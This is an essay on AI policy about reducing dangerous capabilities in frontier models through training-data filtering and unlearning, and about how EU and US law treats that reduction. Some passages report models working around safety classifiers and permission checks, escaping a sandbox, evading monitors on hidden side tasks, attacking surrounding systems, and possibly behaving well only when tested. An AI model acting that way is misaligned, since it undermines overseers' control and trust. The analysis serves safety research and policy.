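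Because each attempt to get past a model's safeguards takes little effort, developers can test those safeguards far more thoroughly than DHS could ever test a plant's security. People spent thousands of hours attacking one set of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden questions. Shah and colleagues accept that such tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but say researchers still need better ways to relate that difficulty to the overall risk.

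**The model may act on its own.** Chlorine leaks if a valve fails, but it does not look for a way around the valve, and AI models sometimes do something close to that. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other AI agents with their checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. During external testing, the model also used a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed computing environment, to read files outside it.

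Safeguards on a model like this have to work even though the model may understand them. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the AI as an untrusted insider, much as CFATS required plants to guard against sabotage by their own staff. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was also among the models best able to complete hidden side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A less capable model would have fewer ways around its controls, so reducing capability would also make the safeguards more effective. Chemical plants don't have this reason to reduce their hazards, because storing less of a chemical doesn't improve the plant's security.

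### Whether safety is a property of the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot make a model safe by changing the model alone, because safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use it. The model often has no information about that setting. A phishing email, for example, may only tell someone about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model does not have access to. A developer could not stop a model from writing such emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

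Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about ordinary biology, so a model that could not help any terrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They want the main defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

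This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, because a model that lacks the context will refuse some innocent requests and answer some harmful ones. Capability reduction avoids this problem because it removes an ability for everyone, so the model does not have to judge anyone's purpose. The objection to capability reduction is that honest users lose the ability along with criminals.

Distinguishing hazard from risk also resolves part of the dispute. The risk from a model depends on its users and on society's defences, but the hazard, which is what its weights can do, is a property of the model. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about safety, reducing a model's capabilities may still be useful.

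Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. A more specific reply is that a few abilities raise the risk in nearly every setting. A public model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon would be dangerous whether a school, a bank or a hospital deployed it, because anyone could use the same model. Anthropic uses roughly this ability as its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it.

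Evidence since 2024 weakens part of the biological argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the relevant information was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, experts rated most of the attack scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible. But these were only written plans. When the company's science fellows tried to design a weapon, reviewers found serious gaps and rated the results only marginally feasible. The tests suggest that models now offer more than a web search, but not that they can overcome the practical obstacles.

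In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that removing abilities can hurt defenders most. If mainstream models can't find software flaws, the people who fix those flaws lose a tool, while determined attackers can train their own models. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, five small teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, used the company's model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic ran the exercise to see whether the model could make up for missing expertise, the same ability that would make it dangerous in an attacker's hands.

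## How far dangerous AI capabilities can be removed

No developer has published a full account of removing a dangerous capability from a frontier model, so AI has no example comparable to the refineries that operate without hydrofluoric acid. A refinery that calls replacing the acid impracticable has to explain how those refineries manage without it. Most of the evidence on AI comes from experiments on much smaller models. Researchers have had their best results by removing text about the dangerous subject from the data before training. When they tried to remove knowledge after training, it often came back with a little more training. There is hardly any public evidence on removing a general skill such as hacking.

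### Training a model without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with text on hazardous biology and some without it. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

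The researchers had an AI model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms, and the researchers removed the roughly 8% of the main collection that it flagged. For a smaller collection used in the last stage of training, they also tried having a classifier check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

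They tested the models on harmless facts that overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know, not on whether the models could help make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

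Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The team tested school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of its measures of useful ability because they overlapped too much with the hazardous knowledge. The results therefore do not show whether a filtered model would be less useful to a vaccine researcher because it knew less virology.

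The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be a better safeguard than ignorance. This training often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user can run such a model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues imitated a determined user by retraining their filtered models on papers about hazardous biology. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Protections that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

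Retraining can also break a protection by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by retraining models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing more about hazardous biology. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much retraining. The 300 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and each retraining run took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think collecting good material would be harder, since the hazardous-biology papers and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000 to put together.

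That cost might stop an amateur, but not a state or a wealthy group. For a published model, the protection also ends once one person pays the cost and shares the retrained weights.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

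Circuit breaking did prevent this, at least while nobody retrained the model. The two methods therefore complement each other. Models with both were also harder to trick with prompts containing worked examples. None of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

The researchers argue that a search tool adds little danger when the user could easily find the information without the model. This is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so when the model can combine dozens of technical papers that the user could not understand.

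For a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, the same weakness could be useful. The developer could leave dual-use facts out of the weights and keep them in a separate library that only trusted users can access. Legitimate scientists would lose less, but the developer would have to guard the library.

### Anthropic's result

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model with the dangerous text and one without. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%.

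Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance. Filtering cut this margin to 5.8 points, removing a third of the measurable knowledge. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, programming, or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the results for mathematics were noisy. Stricter filtering reduced performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

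Anthropic may have found a smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance* did partly because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much training data rather than too little. The models also differed, and Anthropic described the size of its own only as "medium". Anthropic did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues compared six methods of spotting dangerous documents. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained after this double check answered slightly more of the hazardous questions correctly than models trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues think this may be because they had measured accuracy on documents written by AI, which differ from real training text. A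 regulator therefore can't rely on a filter's accuracy score. Someone has to train a model on the filtered text and test it, which is expensive.

### Filtering word by word

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will throw away a long biology article because of one dangerous paragraph, or miss a dangerous sentence on an otherwise harmless page. Stray sentences can matter because a model can learn from them. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

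Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology, a closely related subject.

One study compared two ways of limiting what a model learns from medical words in its training text. Masking left the words in the text but did not reward the model for predicting them, while removal replaced them with a blank marker. The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Filtering out whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30.

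The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so a doctor would have found them useless. They lost a little ability in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from a model's training data made it easier to teach the model which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But a model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

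When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but that makes the model worse at everything else.

### From small models to frontier models

None of these experiments came close to frontier scale, with the possible exception of Anthropic's, whose size is unknown. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the models in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 400 times as many.

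Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models got larger, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful that a search tool supplies.

Larger models also learn from more text, so a filter can miss more hazardous documents. As an invented example, suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones. It would miss 5,000 in a collection of a billion documents and 50,000 in a collection ten times as large. The larger figure is about twice the number of documents O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models, though the missed documents would be spread thinly among harmless ones, which should weaken their effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unanswered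 questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and how to filter in many languages.

Labelling could also become harder. Rathi and Radford identified medical text using AI models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. This may matter less for obvious cases, such as a virology paper, than for text whose danger depends on how someone could combine it with other knowledge.

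AI companies may know more about filtering than they have published. OpenAI says it filtered harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies could afford such experiments but were "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

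### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Developers can filter training data only before pre-training, so using this method on an existing model means training a replacement. Unlearning modifies the finished model and costs much less. In a typical method, the developer trains the model a little further to disrupt its internal processing of text on the unwanted subject while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Afterwards, the model answers questions on the subject badly, as if it had never been trained on it.

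Much of a model's dangerous knowledge often remains after training meant to remove it. A model does not keep each subject in a separate part of its weights, and researchers have not found a reliable way to cut one out. Work that O'Brien and colleagues cite suggests that further training usually makes only shallow changes and leaves the model's underlying capabilities in place. Retraining can then recover the knowledge far faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

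Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method on their largest models. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table sets the amount for unlearning at 1.

| Method | Retraining text needed to restore medical ability |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Masking medical tokens | 3 |
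| Removing medical tokens | 13 |

The unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered ones but improved almost as soon as retraining began. Unlearning also fell further behind filtering as models got larger, which is a bad sign for using it on frontier models.

The table also shows that filtering does not always give strong protection. Document filtering lasted only one and a half times as long as unlearning in these results, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that it outperformed methods applied after training by more than a factor of ten. The two teams used different suppression methods, subjects and tests, so their figures don't contradict each other. But a developer could not assume that filtering a new model's training documents would achieve the larger advantage.

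Tests run soon after unlearning can therefore mislead. A low score shows that the model does not readily produce the knowledge, which may be enough if the developer keeps the weights secret and controls all further training. If others can retrain the model, an evaluator has to try to restore the knowledge before concluding that it is gone. Even if the attempt fails, some doubt remains because someone else may find a better method.

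### Knowledge and skill

The experiments that worked best removed knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. A model trained without those documents cannot easily infer the facts.

Harmful tendencies seem harder to filter out than knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and sometimes found that the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour. Being abusive doesn't require rare facts, and a model may need to be trained on examples of abuse to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

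Cyber capability depends heavily on general skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does in unusual circumstances and test its guesses, and it uses the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could leave hacking manuals and known exploits out of the training data, but a model that programs and reasons well could still rediscover many of the techniques. Leaving out all computer code would prevent that, but it would also remove one of the main reasons people buy the model.

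Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, and that any skill at them probably came from general gains in capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging cyber defence.

Dangerous capabilities in both biology and computing can depend on a mix of knowledge and skill. Some cyberattacks depend on obscure facts about a particular industrial system, which a filter could remove. Planning a biological attack also takes general abilities, such as working out why an experiment failed. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter removes text about a subject, which is not quite the same as the text that makes a model good at it.

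### Attempts to lower cyber capability

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer trying to lower cyber capability in a frontier model. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and conceded that the model trailed its unreleased Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. It did not explain the method in the announcement or say how much it achieved.

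Test scores can't show whether Opus 4.7's weaker cybersecurity performance was deliberate. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the personal blog jcmunera, whose author took the difference to be intentional. But Opus 4.7 was less capable overall, so it would probably have scored lower anyway. It also scored slightly lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, while improving at most other things. That looks more like a deliberate reduction, but its web search score also fell, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want that.

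To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identically trained model whose cyber capabilities had not been reduced, as its researchers did for filtering in their earlier study. If the reduction were well targeted, the two models would differ much more at attacking systems than at ordinary programming. The comparison would also need to include defensive work, where honest users would probably lose most. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much the reduction hurt honest users.

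Anthropic supplemented the reduction by releasing Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. It also invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work.

Developers may be able to limit a model's hacking skill somewhat while still improving its other abilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Opus 5 matched Anthropic's strongest public model on many practical tasks but was weaker at cyber offence, partly because the company had avoided relevant training. Limiting the skill falls short of removing it, and the limit may not last, since the next general improvement could bring the skill anyway.

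### Narrower models and the state of the field in 2026

Some systems lack dangerous general skills because their developers never aimed for them. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes extremely well but can't hold a conversation or carry out a plan. Weaker or more specialised models could also replace frontier models for many everyday chatbot requests, such as summarising a document. But an attacker might split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and take each to a different model, and customers with hard problems would still want the most capable models.

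AI companies, government institutes and academics considered these options at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, as part of an effort to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus. They regarded careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, but said researchers do not yet understand which capabilities it works for. They found that unlearning can make models safer but impair some beneficial uses, and that even versions designed to resist retraining withstand only several hundred steps of it.

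The contributors saw some progress in reducing particular hazardous capabilities, but judged overall that the available methods are not always reliable or competitive in practical use.

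## Whether the law should compel capability reduction in frontier AI

The frontier AI laws in the European Union and several American states mostly require testing, disclosure and some form of protection, and developers choose the measures. These laws do not order developers to remove dangerous abilities from their models. For another group of AI systems, however, European law prioritizes safer design over protective measures, much as it does for machinery.

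### Where European law puts design first

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants. *Article 9* of the Act requires the company that provides such a system to first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The company must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training.

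On its face this is the strictest kind of practicability test, because it does not mention cost. But the article refers to reducing risks, not hazards. A company could argue that refusal training is part of a model's design, and so comply while leaving the dangerous ability in place. It is also unclear how far the duty covers deliberate misuse. Under one clause, the measures address risks from using the system as intended, while another refers to all the risks the company has evaluated, including those from foreseeable misuse. No company has to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

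*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers must test these models, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The article does not rank design above other measures. It does mention the sources of a risk, so the Commission could argue that developers must address the dangerous capability itself, but a developer could reply that a good classifier mitigates the same risk.

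A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A developer that signs it decides whether its model's risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safety or security measures and assesses the model again. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving people access in stages, according to the law firm BCLP. Only the first is clearly hazard reduction, but the code treats all three as possible mitigations. The recitals of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourage methods that lower biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Developers can also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

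The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a developer's own commitments binding, so a developer that promised to retrain a model without certain data could be legally required to do so. The article does not stop the Commission from requesting such a change itself, but most developers would probably offer stronger safeguards first, since these cost less than training a new model.

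### American disclosure laws

California legislators passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, takes what an analysis for the California Assembly called a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties for developers, who must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

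New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer can pass if its plan is to keep a dangerous ability and guard it well. CFATS worked similarly, though it at least required plans to meet performance standards.

There is no federal equivalent. Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An executive order also rules out compulsory licences for new models, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports.

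The federal government has still stopped people from using models. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The controls restricted access but did not change the models' abilities.

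### Guarding GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a developer keeping a dangerous ability and guarding it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a level it had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web file.

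OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires enough safeguards to minimise the risk from a Critical model, even during development. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened these safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and made the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities at first, and more people working on defence would get them later.

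By OpenAI's figures, the refusal training improved a lot. On a set of tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model fell almost fivefold. But Astra is also much better at attacking computers. If a successful misuse of Astra did ten times as much harm as one of Sol (a made-up figure), the expected harm from each of these attempts would roughly double. The classifiers and account checks should stop some of the requests that the model fails to refuse, but OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for all the layers combined.

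OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do on its own. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built decoy targets to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If Astra has lost that tendency, OpenAI has reduced one hazard while leaving the model's hacking skill in place. But Astra might also have left the decoys alone because it recognised them as a test.

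The safeguards can interrupt honest users' work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model.

A rule like Article 9 would have required OpenAI to consider reducing the hacking ability before adding these safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that this was not technically feasible without making Astra a much worse programmer. To judge that argument, an official would have needed evidence about how far hacking skill can be separated from programming skill, and hardly any is public.

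### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in an emergency (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In California, Newsom has recommended new state powers, and Wiblin wants legislators to adopt them (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

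| Proposal | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Refuse approval for the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Kill-switch bill (House) | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
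| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both chambers) | Pause advanced development and ban superintelligence |
| California governor's recommendations | Order an emergency shutdown and cap the computing power that AIs use for AI research |

None of these descriptions includes a power to make a developer remove a particular ability from an existing model. The SAFE draft comes closest, because it would let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials could use this to limit what the next model can do. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models before then.

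A power to block releases can also push a developer to reduce a model's capabilities, depending on how officials test it. Suppose a standard allows testers to get serious help with a weapon in at most 1% of attempts. A model gives this help in 60% of attempts with its safeguards off and in 0.1% with them on. If officials test it with the safeguards on, the model passes and the rule works as a security performance standard. If they test it with the safeguards off, the developer has to make the model less capable or keep it off the market. A bill that never mentions hazard reduction could therefore compel it through a line in the testing rules.

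Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The News International reports that only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. Requiring an imminent risk suits an emergency, but it would be a poor basis for hazard reduction, which works best long before anyone can point to a particular attack.

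Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he still opposes a full pause or ban.

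A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could act to destroy or disempower humanity, and would restrict systems that could help create such AI. It would first pause work on any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. As The Standard describes the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these models. Taken literally, that would also stop a developer from using unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from an existing model.

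Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both numbers are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. California may act sooner. Wiblin points out that the governor and legislature there broadly agree, and that AI companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months.

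### Forbidding a kind of system

Some researchers would forbid certain designs instead of trying to remove individual abilities. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, systems that pursue a goal over a long period. Their main reason is that nobody could test such an agent both safely and reliably. An agent that recognized a test could behave well until the test ended, while a test realistic enough to fool the agent might let it do real harm.

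Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy, is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-prediction program can perform extremely well in one field, and a self-driving car can act without supervision, but neither has all three properties. Limits on systems that combine all three would not affect most specialised tools. A regulator would still have to decide how much of each property is too much, which raises the same weighting problem as an index of inherent safety.

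Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Cohen's co-authors, has proposed a replacement, a non-agentic AI that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Chemical engineers would call this substitution. It is meant to address the danger of a model acting against people's wishes. It would do much less to prevent misuse, since a system that only answers questions could still answer one about a weapon, and people could connect it to software that acts on its answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related objection to regulating models in general, because an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power it runs on.

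Bengio's design would also have to do enough of the work that customers now want from agents. Regulators do not yet have a frontier-scale example to cite.

### Why safeguards may not be enough

The case for compulsion is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. The Commission's power to recall such a model would do little, because it cannot collect every copy, and any dangerous ability the model had at release would remain available. A law that relies on security measures therefore has to forbid the release, while one that requires capability reduction could allow a safer version.

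For models that stay on the developer's computers, supporters of compulsory capability reduction have to show that the safeguards are likely to fail. By OpenAI's own figures, one layer of safeguards still fails fairly often against jailbreaks, and thieves could steal the weights. But the developer can repair its safeguards or shut the model down, whereas the operator at Bhopal could do nothing comparable once the gas had escaped.

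Tests may also make a model look safer than it is. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand why they act as they do. A less capable model can do less harm if its good behaviour in tests was a pretence. This is a good reason to limit general capability or autonomy, but a weaker reason to order the removal of one ability, because a model that can hide its intentions might also hide what it can do.

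The argument from limited liability applies to AI companies too. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This liability would encourage caution about ordinary damage, but the damages from a biological attack could exceed what even a very large company could pay.

### What defenders would lose

While OpenAI was testing Astra on known software flaws, the model found two that nobody had reported, which the company is now disclosing to the software's maintainers. If OpenAI had removed the model's ability to find flaws, it would not have had these to disclose. But *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also warns that such models could enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

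Restricted access is meant to give defenders a capability and keep it from attackers, but in practice it favours those who can get approval. A bank with a large security team will probably qualify before a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software, although attackers may be just as interested in the volunteer's code.

A law could require developers to give the public a less dangerous model while letting them keep a full version for vetted users. The hazard would then be in fewer places, as when chlorine remains only at the factories that make bleach. Anthropic's two products, Fable and Mythos, don't achieve this because they have the same weights. A developer would need to train a separate model for the public or find a reliable way to remove dangerous abilities from a copy, and would still have to guard the full version.

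### Other developers' models

If one company reduces a capability in its model, attackers can look for another model that still has it. This problem is worse for AI than for chemical plants, because an attacker who wants to harm Washington needs a hazardous plant near the city but can use a model trained anywhere.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If the same gap holds for a particular dangerous ability, a law that removed that ability from every closed American model would keep it from most attackers for only about four months. The estimate measures general capability, so the delay could be much longer for a skill that open-weight developers avoid or find hard to copy. Even four months may be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software.

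A law could cover more developers by applying to any model sold in a large market. The EU already does this, and Wiblin thinks California could, within some limits, regulate companies that do business there. Neither the EU nor California could easily stop an anonymous user from downloading weights published abroad.

Displacement is a much weaker objection to capability reduction when the danger is a model acting on its own than when it is terrorists using the model. An agent that cannot break into other companies' systems will not do so, even if other developers sell agents that can. Displacement likewise matters much less for chemical accidents.

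### Checking that an ability is gone

Safeguards are easier to test than capability removal. An inspector can see that a chlorine tank is empty, but can't be sure that a model has lost an ability, even after trying and failing to restore it.

A regulator could inspect the developer's work instead of the result. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see which documents a filter removed and which tests the developer ran afterwards. Inspection would catch a company that did nothing, but it would not prove that the filter worked, because Anthropic's experiment showed that even a carefully checked filter can fail.

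Computing power is easier to measure than capability, which may explain why the SAFE draft also allows limits on the inputs used to develop a model. But a cap on computing would reduce a model's ability to help with medical research as much as its ability to hack, so it is more like limiting the size of every chemical plant than replacing one dangerous chemical. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so officials would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

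A regulator can at least compare how far two toxic clouds from a chemical plant would spread, but has no equally good measure for AI. The lack of such a measure is a strong reason against a law that simply bans dangerous AI capabilities, but a weaker reason against one that requires developers to do specific, checkable work.

### Knowledge about biological weapons

Detailed knowledge of biological weapons is the best candidate for compulsory reduction, because researchers have had some success in keeping it out of small models by filtering the training data. A duty to assess would require a developer to consider filtering before training starts, and to record what it removed, how it checked the result and what useful ability the model lost. EU law already protects the trade secrets that regulators obtain under Article 55, so developers could give them the details in confidence.

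A duty that applies only to new designs, like the one EPA proposed in 2026, also makes more sense for frontier AI than for chemical plants. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule limited to new training runs would soon cover most of the models people use. Dangerous open-weight models would remain available, but they would fall behind newer ones.

A duty to justify would require developers to explain a decision not to filter their training data. A developer might have evidence that filtering would ruin the model for vaccine research, or that a search tool would restore everything the filter removed. Regulators could compare explanations from different developers, which would make weak ones easier to spot.

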